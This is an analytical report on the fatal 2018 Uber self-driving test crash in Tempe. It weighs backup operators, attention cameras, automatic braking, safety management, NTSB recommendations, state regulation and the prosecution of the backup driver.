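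"Machines supervising the driver" is also too broad a label for what Uber did, because only the attention camera supervises the driver. Volvo's automatic braking is a check on Uber's computer, or on the computer and the driver together. Keeping an object's tracking history makes the computer a better driver. The more general claim that Uber came to depend less on a person reacting in time is easier to defend.

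### Finding 14 and Landsberg's statement

The NTSB came closest to judging the two-person crew in finding 14 of its final report, where it cautiously concluded that the second operator and the camera begin to address the oversight failures. The finding does not rank the two measures. The NTSB meant Uber's oversight of its drivers, not the drivers' oversight of the car, so it was treating the second operator partly as someone who watches the driver. Elsewhere, it described the second operator as a reminder of the driver's responsibilities.

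The finding is hard to cite for only one side, because the person in the passenger seat checks both the machine and the driver. The NTSB's wording doesn't settle the matter either. It called the new camera system a "crucial change", but it also considered the 2017 decision to remove the second operator especially significant, because Uber had already weakened the car's other safeguards.

Vice Chairman Bruce Landsberg's statement, filed six days after the NTSB adopted the report, is just as hard to assign to either reading. He complained that Uber had put cameras in its cars but that no one was monitoring them to see whether drivers obeyed the phone rule. "Trust but verify!" he added. A conscientious manager could have satisfied him by watching the footage, without any new equipment. But he also described people as notoriously poor monitors and thought that, in hindsight, Volvo's system had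 been better able to detect a pedestrian in those circumstances. His slogan leaves open who or what should do the verifying. Uber's eventual arrangement, in which a camera detects the lapse and a supervisor reviews it, would seem to meet his complaint, provided supervisors opened the reports.

### Replaying the crash with the new software

Another way to compare the changes is to imagine the Tempe car with each one in place and work through the last six seconds before the crash again.

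At the NTSB's request, Uber ATG ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. The new software correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at a distance of about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. In the simulation, the car began what Uber called controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact and did not hit her. At 4.5 seconds the car was still in the bend, where the NTSB thought that even an attentive driver might not have spotted her.

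Four seconds before impact, the car was about 76 metres from where it hit Herzberg. By the author's calculation, steady braking at 2.6 metres per second squared would have stopped it within that distance, and the old software could already brake at 7. Even under the old jerk limit, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres. Nearly all of the benefit in Uber's simulation therefore came from recognising Herzberg and predicting her path, and very little came from removing action suppression or from the new braking limits.

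That result reflects well on the software but gives little support to either reading of the remedy. In the simulation, neither the software nor the driver supervises the other. The car drives properly on its own, whether or not the driver is watching the road.

One reason to discount the simulation result is that Uber ran the simulation itself. Another is that the software contained changes beyond those Uber described to investigators. More importantly, Uber's engineers had every reason to study this crash closely. Success on a known case is weak evidence of how the software would handle the next unusual pedestrian, and a backup driver is there for unforeseen cases.

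If the better tracking had failed and the software had again recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, the braking changes would have mattered a good deal. By the author's calculation, the higher jerk limit lets the brakes reach full force in 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4. The table extends that calculation to the speed at impact, using both the car's recorded speed of 43 mph and the 25 mph at which Uber resumed testing. It does not include any further delay in the brakes themselves.

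| Response 1.2 seconds before impact | Impact speed, starting from 43 mph | Impact speed, starting from 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| One-second delay and no hard braking, as in Tempe | 39 mph (recorded) | About 25 mph |
| Immediate braking, old jerk limit | About 35 mph | About 14 mph |
| Immediate braking, new jerk limit | About 25 mph | None; stops about 2.5 metres short |

At the Tempe speed, the car would still have hit Herzberg even with the delay removed and the jerk limit raised, though much more slowly. An outside estimate comes out close to this. In UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn't Set to Stop*, the engineer Todd Humphreys calculated from the NTSB's preliminary figures that 1.3 seconds of braking could have slowed the car from 43 to 24 mph, which would have given her a better chance of surviving. (The laboratory's page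 attributes the late decision to brake to Volvo's system. It was Uber's software that made it.)

The right-hand column shows how much the lower test speed contributed. At 25 mph, the new braking could have prevented the collision even if the software had been as slow to identify what it was detecting as it was in Tempe. At 45 mph, Uber would also have needed the better tracking, Volvo's equipment, or a person to intervene.

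### Replaying it with Volvo's brakes

Volvo's simulation is the best evidence that a machine can prevent a crash when both the driver and the ADS fail. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations although the simulated driver did nothing, so the result did not depend on human oversight. The automatic braking began 1.1 seconds after the warning, so it would have acted before any driver who took longer than that to respond.

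The simulated result depends heavily on the assumption of ideal sensors. In the NTSB's account, the simulated system treated Herzberg as on a collision path once she was fully within the radar's range and the camera's view, at about 50 metres. The car covers that distance in roughly 2.5 seconds, so the warning must have sounded almost as soon as the system could have detected her. A real camera at night might need longer, and a delay of half a second would take up a large part of the 1.4 seconds the system had for braking.

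The speeds in the three remaining cases, all below 10 mph, also look optimistic at first. Even for a cyclist, Volvo's system could slow the car by no more than 30 mph, and the car was travelling at over 43 mph when the braking would have begun, which leaves at least 13 mph. The figures are consistent if the simulation also included the slowing that the ADS had already planned for the coming turn, which took the real car down to 39 mph, but the NTSB did not explain this.

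Thatcham Research's track test avoids the main weakness of the simulation. It used a real car with real sensors, and neither Volvo nor Uber ran it. The NTSB's summary does not give the number of runs or how often the car avoided the dummy completely, so the test supports the direction of Volvo's result but not the figure of 17 out of 20. That is probably enough to conclude that keeping Volvo's system on has the best evidence of all the changes that could have worked in the last two seconds, and the equipment was already in the car.

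### Replaying it with the chime

The driver's final glance at the console began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds. Would a chime from an attention camera during that glance have given her time to stop?

That depends first on how late braking could still have worked. The NTSB put the latest moment at about 2 seconds before impact. It appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time available. This is cautious, because a braking car covers less ground in the same time than one that keeps its speed. At the rate the police measured, the car could have stopped from 44 mph in about 21 metres, and in the crash it covered its last 21 metres in about 1.2 seconds. On distance alone, full braking as late as 1.2 seconds before impact would have stopped the car short of Herzberg. No driver reaches full braking instantly, so the real deadline was probably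 between the two figures.

The driver's reaction time matters just as much, and the drive provides one measurement of it. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted her that the ADS was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. That was a routine handover, so she may have had no reason to hurry. A quick response to a chime might take 1.5 seconds, though this is an assumption. In that time, she would have to look up, find a dark figure on the road, understand the danger and move her foot to the brake.

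The table lists three possible delays for the chime because the NTSB's "several seconds" is vague. The author calculated the outcomes using the more generous, distance-based deadline.

| Chime sounds after | Time left before impact | If she brakes 1.5 seconds after the chime | If she brakes 3 seconds after the chime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 4 seconds | Stops short | Hits at about 15 mph |
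| 3 seconds | 3 seconds | Stops short by a few metres | Does not brake before impact |
| 4 seconds | 2 seconds | Hits at about 30 mph | Does not brake before impact |

The chime would have saved Herzberg in two of the six cases, or in only one if the NTSB's stricter deadline is right. The top row is probably too favorable to Uber's system, since "several seconds" more naturally means at least three seconds than two. A driver who had been watching the road all along would have had a much better chance of saving her than one who had just been alerted by a chime.

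Even these figures may overstate the driver's ability to respond. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, criticised the Tempe police for using data from drivers of ordinary cars to judge what she could have done. It argued that people supervising a reliable automated system perform worse than people who are driving, and that this is a natural response to the task, whatever their intentions. If so, 1.5 seconds is optimistic for someone who has been watching the car drive itself for 19 minutes, even without a phone.

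The chime would sound for any long glance away from the road, whether or not anything was ahead, so the driver could not have learned about Herzberg from the sound alone. Volvo's warning would have come at 2.5 seconds and only because of a hazard, which makes it a better reason to brake at once.

### Could the second operator have braked?

A passenger watching the road would have had a clear view of Herzberg once the car left the bend, 3.9 seconds before impact, but it is less certain what that person could have done. The NTSB described the second operator as someone able to detect a hazard and act to prevent a crash, but it did not explain how. None of the descriptions of the role mentions a passenger-side brake.

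In *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, which compares backup drivers with driving instructors, Templeton pointed out that many cars for student drivers have a second brake pedal for the instructor. Uber's passenger apparently had no such pedal and would have had to shout.

A passenger could probably have reached one control, a red knob on the centre console to the right of the gear lever. Pushing it down switched off the ADS. That alone would not have stopped the car, and it would have handed control to a driver who was looking at a phone. But in the Tempe car, Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking were active whenever the ADS was off, so pushing the knob could in principle have switched on the one system capable of stopping in time. Whether Volvo's system would have been ready within a second or two is unknown, and no passenger could be expected to think of it. Since December 2018 Volvo's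 system has stayed on even when the ADS is driving, so the knob is no longer needed to activate it.

If the passenger needed one second to recognise Herzberg and call out, and the driver took another 1.5 seconds to look up and brake, braking would have begun 1.4 seconds before impact. That just meets the distance-based deadline but misses the NTSB's. A second brake pedal for the passenger might have saved most of the driver's 1.5 seconds. It seems a cheap addition for a company that wanted the second person to be a real safeguard, though a passenger who brakes while the driver is already steering around a hazard could create new problems.

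All of this assumes that the co-pilot was watching the road. Uber ATG wrote that the co-pilot made notes on a laptop, while the NTSB described a tablet. A co-pilot typing notes about an unusual event on either device isn't watching the road for another.

### Stopping the distraction before the last six seconds

So far the comparison favours machines in the last seconds before a crash, when Volvo's automatic brakes respond faster than a driver can and a chime or a shout works only if everyone reacts well. But the driver had been looking down for a total of nearly 11 minutes, about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads. If someone or something had stopped the driver from watching television earlier in the drive, Herzberg would not have needed saving in the last two seconds.

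A second person could have done this without any special skill. Someone in the next seat could have seen the phone in the centre console. Templeton writes on Brad Ideas that the second operator's role includes keeping the driver on task. That takes little more than a remark. Most people would also be embarrassed to watch a show at work next to a colleague who is supposed to be watching the same road. This is a guess about behaviour, and colleagues can tolerate each other's bad habits, but it is hard to imagine the same 39 minutes on public roads with an alert passenger in the car.

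The attention camera could also have alerted the driver many times. A chime after three or four seconds would have interrupted the 26.5-second glance about 23 minutes before the crash. In the last three minutes, a camera with a three-second threshold would have sounded about six times before the final glance, once during a glance of 6.9 seconds. She had already responded to a sound from the car on the same drive. She might have looked up each time and gone back to the phone, but the camera would also have reported each chime to her supervisor, and she would presumably have known that.

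That last point seems to matter more than the camera, because the Tempe car already had one pointed at the driver. She had signed an authorisation for Uber to take video or photographs, which the NTSB found in her training file, and an undertaking to follow the company's driver policies. Posters next to the drivers' lounge also reminded staff not to use phones in the driver's seat, but none of this stopped her. A camera that records for months without consequences is easy to ignore, and Uber had given her no reason to think anyone was watching.

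The chime sounds within seconds, so this part of the remedy is a machine supervising a person. The human supervisor responds more slowly. Backup drivers in Tempe met a supervisor for 10 to 15 minutes after each shift, which would have been a natural time to review the day's alerts but too late to save Herzberg. To stop the phone use that night, a supervisor would have had to open the report of the 26.5-second glance within about 20 minutes and contact the car. The NTSB described no requirement in Uber's new procedures to act that quickly, only that the supervisor examined the video and decided whether to act.

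Human review would also have been harder to sustain in a large programme. With two cars on a one-mile loop, a supervisor could plausibly watch every clip. In Tempe, the drivers had worked in ten shift teams, with an average of one or two supervisors per team. If the 40-car fleet there had produced frequent alerts, supervisors would have had to let some wait or trust the software to rank them. The remedy would then have moved further towards machines supervising the driver, without anyone deciding to make that change.

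On balance, the two readings apply to different parts of the drive. After the driver looked down for the last time, the changes most likely to have saved Herzberg were those that did not depend on a person. Of these, independent evidence supports Volvo's braking more strongly than Uber's new software. Before then, the second operator was probably the strongest measure, because someone in the next seat could have objected to the phone before the car left the garage. The chime ranks next because it could have interrupted her repeatedly, though it could not have taken the phone away.

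## The view that safety management and regulation mattered more than the crew

Before the crash, Uber ATG had tried a second operator and a camera facing the driver, the two measures most likely to have stopped the driver watching television. Restoring them would leave open why the company dropped the second operator and neglected the camera, and what would stop another developer from doing the same. The NTSB traced the failures of both the crew and the software to how Uber ATG's managers ran the division. It also thought regulators had done too little to make them run it better.

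### What Uber ATG lacked

The NTSB describes safety culture as the values, attitudes and skills that shape how an organisation approaches safety. These are hard to observe directly, so much of its case is based on how Uber ATG was organised. In March 2018 ATG had no safety division, no safety plan assigning responsibility for assessing risk, and no dedicated safety manager for its road tests. The head of operations did that job as an extra duty, without experience in safety management, so the person running the tests was also supposed to judge whether they were too risky.

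According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report*, Uber ATG had a technical team working on system safety but nobody equivalent for operational safety, which covers how people use and supervise the cars. Instead of a plan, staff had Uber's corporate "norms", such as "We do the right thing. Period." and "We make bold bets", which gave no guidance on how often managers should check drivers' footage.

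The NTSB's preferred remedy was a safety management system (SMS), an organisation-wide procedure for controlling risk that is best known from aviation. An SMS has four parts, and the NTSB found Uber ATG deficient in all four.

| Part of an SMS | Purpose | Uber ATG in March 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Sets methods, duties and lines of responsibility | No safety plan; managers applied some rules only sporadically |
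| Safety risk management | Decides when a hazard needs a new or better control | Too few backup safeguards for software with known limits |
| Safety assurance | Checks that controls work and looks for new hazards | Managers had footage of the drivers but rarely watched it |
| Safety promotion | Trains staff and communicates safety rules | Drivers did not sign the phone or disciplinary rules individually |

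The removal of the second operator shows how the parts of an SMS should work together. Under an SMS, Uber would have had to assess that change before making it, knowing that Volvo's automatic braking was off and that Uber's software waited a second for the driver to act. Uber would then have checked whether drivers working alone still watched the road. It should also have treated the 18 drivers caught breaking the phone rule as evidence that the rule wasn't working, not only as disciplinary cases.

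This explanation can become circular if the evidence for a poor safety culture is the same failure to watch drivers that the culture is supposed to explain. The best independent evidence is that Uber ATG didn't follow its own drug-testing policy, because the NTSB ruled out impairment of the driver as a factor in the crash. The policy required tests before hiring, at random, on suspicion and after a crash, yet the driver never took one. Her supervisor arrived at the scene soon after the crash, but neither the supervisor nor any other manager asked her to take a test. Uber ATG overlooked this unrelated safety rule even after a death, so it probably had a general problem with safety, not just a problem with one driver.

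### Robbie Miller's email

On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing-operations group, emailed a warning to seven executives and lawyers, including the vice president for software and Eric Meyhofer, the head of the self-driving unit. The email, revealed by The Information, said that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the backup driver's behaviour or the technology. Miller also complained that the company had not trained drivers properly and had kept some who made repeated mistakes.

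Miller cited one car that had driven along a pavement for several metres and another that had avoided a crash only because the vehicle in the next lane swerved, MyJoyOnline reported. He said senior managers left the logs of such incidents unreviewed for days or weeks. He recommended cutting the fleet by up to 85 percent, stopping tests after every accident and reviewing even minor incidents immediately. He also wanted a co-driver back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018).

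Miller wrote that a car "was damaged nearly every other day in February", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). That would be about 14 incidents in a month, whereas the NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents under computer control in the year and a half before Herzberg's death. Miller was presumably including minor scrapes and damage that happened while people were driving. He left Uber that month and later joined a self-driving truck company led by Anthony Levandowski, whom Uber had fired. But he wrote the email before the crash, so he wasn't criticizing Uber in hindsight.

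Uber had five days to act on Miller's long memo before Herzberg died, which is a short time for a large company. But it stopped testing within a day of her death. When it resumed, it brought back the co-driver and used just two cars, a deeper cut than Miller had proposed.

Uber ATG's later system for reporting concerns would have given Miller a formal way to ask for a halt. The Los Angeles Times reported that employees could use it anonymously and had already begun to. Another manager still warned Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, privately, in an email sent when the self-driving project was about five years old. It said that the unit had made little progress. Amir Efrati of The Information reported that the manager wanted to speak up "before a disaster befalls us". The manager may have meant a commercial disaster, but also wrote that the car struggled with simple routes.

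### The outside review and the new safety department

Claims Journal (2018) reported that by May 2018 Uber had hired Christopher Hart to advise it on safety culture. The outside review he helped lead recommended a safety management system, built with help from people who had built one before. It also called for a senior manager for operational safety, better channels for staff feedback and an up-to-date job description for every post. The job descriptions mattered because Uber ATG had given a safety manager's duties to someone with another job.

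The review and the NTSB reached similar conclusions, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because Uber commissioned the review and Hart had once chaired the NTSB. The reviewers drew on examples from aviation and energy, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for “Tractable, Credible” Safety Metrics*. Those industries have long experience managing hazardous operations, but they don't usually test unfinished software near pedestrians.

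Uber ATG followed much of the advice. It set up a safety department under an experienced safety manager, moved the training and operational safety teams there from the operations department, and recruited the head of operational safety from aviation. The new arrangement separated the people who checked the tests from those who developed and ran them, which was probably its most useful feature.

Uber's safety management system (SMS) was still "in its infancy" when investigators visited in May 2019, five months after the cars had gone back on the road, and the company expected to need four or five years to complete it. By 2020 Uber ATG's director of organisational safety, Christopher SanGiovanni, was describing the system to other developers. FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety* reported that the company had implemented it, though this was probably true of only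 parts of the system. The safety report that Uber filed that August also announced an independent advisory board, according to Transport Topics.

The slow start would not have surprised the outside reviewers. The Los Angeles Times noted that they quoted the psychologist James Reason, who held that a safety culture develops gradually from practical measures and shared learning and doesn't appear ready-made after a disaster. Joan Claybrook, who ran NHTSA under President Carter, doubted that Uber would take the work seriously enough. She told the newspaper that safety had never been Uber's first priority and that companies should not test driverless cars on public roads.

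The NTSB was more hopeful and suggested that the organisational changes might bring the most long-term benefit of anything Uber had done, though it gave no figures to support this. A reasonable argument for the claim is that a second operator can spot a pedestrian, but a working safety department might notice the next bad decision before it puts anyone in danger. However, a safety department prevents crashes only by making sure that the crew, cameras and brakes work as they should, and Uber's cars ran for months with those safeguards in place when the safety management system had barely begun. Management mattered more than the crew mainly in that managers decided whether the cars would have a proper crew.

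### The six recommendations and their status

The NTSB addressed only one of its six recommendations to Uber ATG. It saw Uber as one of many developers testing on public roads and wanted regulators to check the others. On 11 December 2019 the NTSB (2019) wrote to all four recipients and asked each to reply within 90 days.

The table gives the status of each recommendation as listed on two NTSB web pages, *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* and *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*. The NTSB last updated the second page on 21 April 2026.

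| Number | Recipient | Request | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Make developers submit a safety self-assessment for road tests | Open, unacceptable response (April 2026) |
| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate the assessments continually, including how companies monitor backup drivers | Open, unacceptable response (April 2026) |
| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require an application with a plan for crash risk and inattentive drivers | Open, awaiting response (April 2026) |
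| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have experts evaluate applications before granting permits | Open, awaiting response (April 2026) |
| H-19-51 | American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and urge them to adopt the measures recommended to Arizona | Closed 15 December 2020 |
| H-19-52 | Uber ATG | Complete its SMS | Closed 26 April 2024 |

The closure of recommendation H-19-52 is weak evidence that anyone finished the safety management system. Uber had sold its self-driving division by then, and the NTSB gives a closing date but no reason. The closure of H-19-51 doesn't show that any state changed its rules, because the motor vehicle association, which represents state and local officials, could only inform and encourage them.

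Arizona's status suggests that the NTSB was still waiting for a reply. If so, the answer it had requested from Governor Ducey was more than six years overdue by April 2026. NHTSA did reply, but the NTSB rejected its answer.

### NHTSA's case for voluntary reports

In the United States, NHTSA regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. The NTSB pointed out that a test car with a backup driver doesn't fit this division well, because it may be unclear whether the computer or the person is in control. NHTSA had no safety standard for automated driving systems. It also didn't require automatic emergency braking, so Uber broke no federal standard by letting Volvo's version switch off.

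NHTSA published guidance in September 2017 that listed 12 safety areas, such as crashworthiness and data recording, for developers to cover in voluntary self-assessments. The guidance only encouraged companies to consider whether monitoring the person behind the wheel was "reasonable and appropriate".

NHTSA (2020) replied to the NTSB on 6 March, four days before the deadline. James Owens, its acting administrator, wrote that the agency shared the NTSB's concern about road tests but would not make the reports compulsory. He argued that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information for safety, and that until they did, voluntary disclosure was the best and quickest way to achieve transparency and safety. NHTSA promised to reconsider the recommendations when there was more agreement, and asked the NTSB to rate its response as acceptable.

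The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, had anticipated much of this when he gave evidence to a Senate committee the day after the board adopted the Tempe report. In his written testimony, *Highly Automated Vehicles* (2019), he accepted that it was difficult to devise a "vision test" for a self-driving car. Contrary to NHTSA, he concluded that without a single measure of performance, a regulator has to look at all of a developer's safeguards together. He thought the 12 areas NHTSA had already listed could provide a minimum standard for doing so.

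Sumwalt's argument is stronger than NHTSA's, at least for test cars. NHTSA was right that nobody knew how to grade driving software. But a reviewer could still have asked Uber whether the factory automatic braking was on, how many people were in the car, and who checked the drivers' footage and how often. The answers would have revealed most of what went wrong with Uber's supervision.

Voluntary disclosure had also produced little. In November 2018 Philip Koopman estimated on Safe Autonomy that about 90 percent of companies had published no safety report. Uber filed its first one more than seven months after the crash. Ensar Becic of the NTSB told the panel covered by FreightWaves that 23 of the 66 companies with permits to test in California had submitted an assessment by 2020. He said some were detailed and technical, while others were "marketing brochures".

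In Uber's 2018 safety report, quoted by the Los Angeles Times, Khosrowshahi wrote that competition might lead developers to keep quiet about unsolved problems. He hoped for a culture of transparency, but the incentive he described is another reason to doubt that companies would disclose problems voluntarily, and so an argument for requiring them to.

The recommendation that NHTSA evaluate the reports matters more than the one that it require them, because a company could meet a filing requirement with promotional material. The NTSB kept pressing for both. Its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), a response to an early notice that NHTSA might write rules, cited the lessons of Tempe and attached a list of recommendations that still needed action. In April 2026 the NTSB found that there were still no federal requirements for managing risk in tests on public roads.

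### Arizona and Pennsylvania after the crash

Arizona acted against Uber but did not change the state's own rules. Fortune (2018) reported on 24 March that state officials had said that week they had no plans to change their hands-off approach. On 26 March, Governor Ducey suspended Uber's tests.

On 1 March, less than three weeks before Herzberg died, he had signed a new executive order on testing. It required companies testing cars with nobody inside to declare in writing that the cars met certain conditions, such as being able to stop safely if the system failed. The state had no process for checking these declarations. Companies that kept a person in the car didn't have to make a declaration, and only had to follow the laws that applied to any other vehicle. The order therefore treated having a person in the car as a sufficient safeguard.

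In October 2018 Ducey ordered the creation of an institute to research automated vehicles and recommend policy. But when the NTSB finished its investigation a year later, any other developer could still test in Arizona as Uber had on the night of the crash.

Pennsylvania had no guidance on road tests when Uber was testing on Pittsburgh's streets before the crash. The state published guidance in July 2018, and officials told investigators that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced it. Developers seeking a permit had to describe their cars and drivers, confirm that they had already tested the cars under controlled conditions, and explain how they would prevent fatigue and inattention.

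On roads with limits above 25 mph, the rule required the developer to have either a second person in the front passenger seat or enhanced training for a driver working alone. The training option makes the rule a good deal weaker, and the Associated Press's account left it out. Uber had cut its crews partly to put more cars on the road, so it might well have chosen the training for the 45 mph road in Tempe. More training would probably not have saved Herzberg, because the driver had passed a three-week course and the NTSB ruled out her knowledge of the system as a factor.

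Pennsylvania did not require a permit, but all six developers testing there had obtained one by the time of the NTSB's report, so they evidently valued the state's approval. The state had sent every application back for clarification or more documents before approving it, so officials seem to have read what the companies submitted. All six companies also used two people in each car.

California made permits compulsory and required special training for backup drivers, crash reports and an annual count of how often the driver or the system had switched off automated control. Critics of the annual count, including Koopman, warned that it could encourage developers to lower their numbers by letting the computer keep driving in situations where it ought to hand over. The NTSB didn't recommend either state's rules as a model, because no comprehensive study had measured whether those rules made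 testing safer.

### Approval before testing and reporting after a crash

A regulator that approves tests can refuse a bad plan before it endangers anyone. Crash reports can help a regulator find defects and demand repairs, but only after something has gone wrong, so they can't replace the checks on developers' safety plans that the NTSB recommended to NHTSA and Arizona.

NHTSA has relied more on the second approach. When the NTSB asked it to check that makers of partly automated cars limited where drivers could use the systems, NHTSA answered that it would act if it found a pattern of defects. Sumwalt called this "reactive, rather than proactive". NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 has since required manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driving automation.

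Such reports depend on what the manufacturer knows. The NTSB found that Ford had no way to learn about crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia that involved its partly automated cars. In 2026 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require new partly automated cars to notify their manufacturers of crashes automatically. A company with its own employee in every test car should be able to learn of crashes from that employee.

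Uber's test cars had rarely been the striking vehicle, so a regulator reading the company's crash reports would mostly have seen other drivers running into them. The drivers caught with phones and the near miss in Miller's email were better warnings, but a rule requiring crash reports wouldn't have revealed either.

Approval would have had a better chance, because an honest application would have shown that Uber was testing with a single backup driver in a car travelling at 45 mph with its factory emergency braking off. But much of the rest would have looked respectable. Uber ATG banned phones, filmed its drivers, trained them for three weeks and had a drug-testing policy modelled on federal rules for commercial drivers. An official would have had to ask for the records, and keep asking after the tests began, to find out how little of this its managers enforced. The recommendation to NHTSA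 calls for such "ongoing" evaluation, but the two to Arizona cover only the permit application.

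## The prosecution of the driver and the dispute over responsibility

Rafaela Vasquez, the backup driver in the Tempe crash, is the only person Arizona prosecutors charged over Elaine Herzberg's death. The state's police and prosecutors spent more than five years on her conduct, but Arizona never made Uber explain how it supervised its backup drivers. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence than the negligent homicide in her indictment, so no trial jury weighed her conduct against Uber's.

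### The police investigation

Uber's staff and the Tempe police began working together on the night of the crash. According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), an officer told Uber representatives at the scene that the police would need the company's help, probably for months. The software was proprietary, so only Uber could explain what the car had done. Three days later, Uber told police and federal investigators that the system had detected Herzberg and done nothing to avoid her, and that avoiding her had been Vasquez's job.

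The police could hardly have investigated the crash without Uber's help, but this meant that their main source of technical evidence was a company that might itself face charges.

Vasquez talked freely that night. An officer gave her sobriety tests, which she passed, and read her her rights. He told her that a criminal case was a "hypothetical possibility" but that he didn't foresee one. By the end of the next day, the police had a warrant for her phones that listed vehicular manslaughter as the suspected crime. When officers came to collect them, she first said only her work phone had been in the car, then handed over two phones.

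Relying on dark camera footage, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, at first told the San Francisco Chronicle that the crash would have been difficult for a person or a computer to avoid. Three months later, after visibility tests and a report from the streaming service Hulu, her department called the crash "entirely avoidable", as Insurance Journal (2019) reported. Hulu's records showed that Vasquez's personal phone had been streaming the talent show *The Voice*.

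### The settlements and the decision not to charge Uber

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter ten days after the crash. The daughter, Christine Wood, told Wired that the sum was in the low millions. Months later, the company settled with Herzberg's parents and son. Vasquez's lawyers later suggested that Uber had paid quickly to avoid discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when the other side can demand documents. They were guessing at the motive, but the settlements did remove the plaintiffs with the best claim to see those documents.

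Wood also sued the state of Arizona for negligence. The state argued that Uber was "vicariously liable", meaning legally responsible for what its employee did at work. The court dismissed the suit.

The Maricopa County Attorney's Office would normally have handled the criminal case, but it had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Yavapai County. On 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She returned the case to Maricopa County to consider other charges and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, because she thought the video probably didn't show the events accurately.

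Her decision is hard to assess because she gave no reasons. She may have thought that no one at Uber had the state of mind a criminal charge requires, or that the link between a staffing decision and the death was too indirect. She also had less information than later critics, since the NTSB published its findings on Uber's safety culture more than eight months after her decision. Her letter covers only the corporation and doesn't mention individual managers.

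Polk's reason for returning the case to Maricopa County is easier to criticise. The county's prosecutors had stepped aside because of their office's relationship with Uber, and Polk reasoned that this conflict of interest ended once Uber was no longer a suspect. But the office then prosecuted Vasquez, a former Uber employee. Her obvious defence was that Uber was to blame, so prosecuting her meant arguing about Uber's conduct anyway.

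### The case for charging the driver

A Maricopa County grand jury indicted Vasquez on 27 August 2020 for negligent homicide with a dangerous instrument, and she pleaded not guilty on 15 September, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Operator of self-driving Uber that struck, killed Tempe woman pleads not guilty*. She faced four to eight years in prison.

Prosecutors had to prove criminal negligence. In Arizona this means failing to perceive a serious risk, when that failure is a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. They also had to prove that Herzberg would have lived but for Vasquez's conduct.

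Engadget's *Uber backup driver charged with negligent homicide in self-driving accident* reported that Allister Adel, then the county attorney, presented the charge as a matter of distracted driving. On this view, a person at the wheel has a duty to watch the road even when a computer is steering. Vasquez's job made that duty unusually clear, because Uber employed her to catch the computer's mistakes and banned phones at the wheel. If she started a television show on her phone and watched it, she knowingly broke the most important rule.

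Street safety advocates thought the charge against Vasquez was too narrow. Streetsblog's *Human Driver of 'Driverless' Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported their objection that prosecutors had ignored her employer, the carmaker and whoever designed the road. The carmaker seems the weakest of these targets, since Volvo's own braking system would probably have helped if it had been on. But the law of causation allows more than one culprit for a death, so a case against Uber would not have required prosecutors to drop the one against Vasquez.

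### What the grand jury heard

In 2021 Vasquez's lawyers, Marci Kratter and Albert Morrison, asked the court to send the case back to a grand jury. In *Defendant’s Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, they complained that the jurors never heard about automation complacency, the NTSB's report, the removal of the second operator or Volvo's simulation of the crash.

The defence lawyers also described a 48-minute recorded call in which an Uber technical program manager warned the lead detective not to trust the company. According to their summary, the caller said that Uber had moved to one driver per car without an approved safety assessment and that other operators had fallen asleep in the cars. He also said that two years before the crash he had proposed ways to prevent inattention, which his superiors rejected. This is the defence's account of one unnamed employee's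 claims, but the part about the safety assessment is consistent with the NTSB's findings.

Kratter and Morrison's most specific complaint was about the reaction time that Detective Kasey Marsland of the Tempe police used in his calculations. Marsland told the jurors that an average driver could have stopped in time. He had estimated that such a driver would notice Herzberg from 143 feet away, and his report gave a normal range of reaction times of 0.6 to 1.25 seconds. He testified that he always used the highest value. According to Kratter and Morrison, he actually based his conclusion on a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, which he had estimated from Vasquez's eye movements. When he used 1.25 seconds, he calculated that the car would have hit Herzberg at 12 mph.

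The figures support the lawyers' argument on this point. The table uses Marsland's speed of 43.5 mph and braking distance of 68.5 feet, and extends his method to the 243 feet at which the NTSB thought an attentive driver should have seen the pedestrian.

| Distance at which the driver notices Herzberg | Reaction time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 143 feet (police) | 0.5 seconds | Stops about 42 feet short |
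| 143 feet (police) | 1.25 seconds | Hits her at about 12 mph |
| 243 feet (NTSB) | 1.25 seconds | Stops about 95 feet short |
| 243 feet (NTSB) | 2.5 seconds | Stops about 15 feet short |

If Marsland testified as the lawyers describe, he misled the jurors about how sure his result was. But the error helps Vasquez less than it first appears. Starting from the NTSB's 243 feet makes the crash easier to avoid, though her lawyers wrote that it would have led to "a completely different conclusion". They also pointed out that the jurors had heard no evidence that a collision at 12 mph would have killed Herzberg. That weakens their own case on causation, because if an attentive driver would have hit Herzberg at a speed she would probably have survived, inattention still caused her death.

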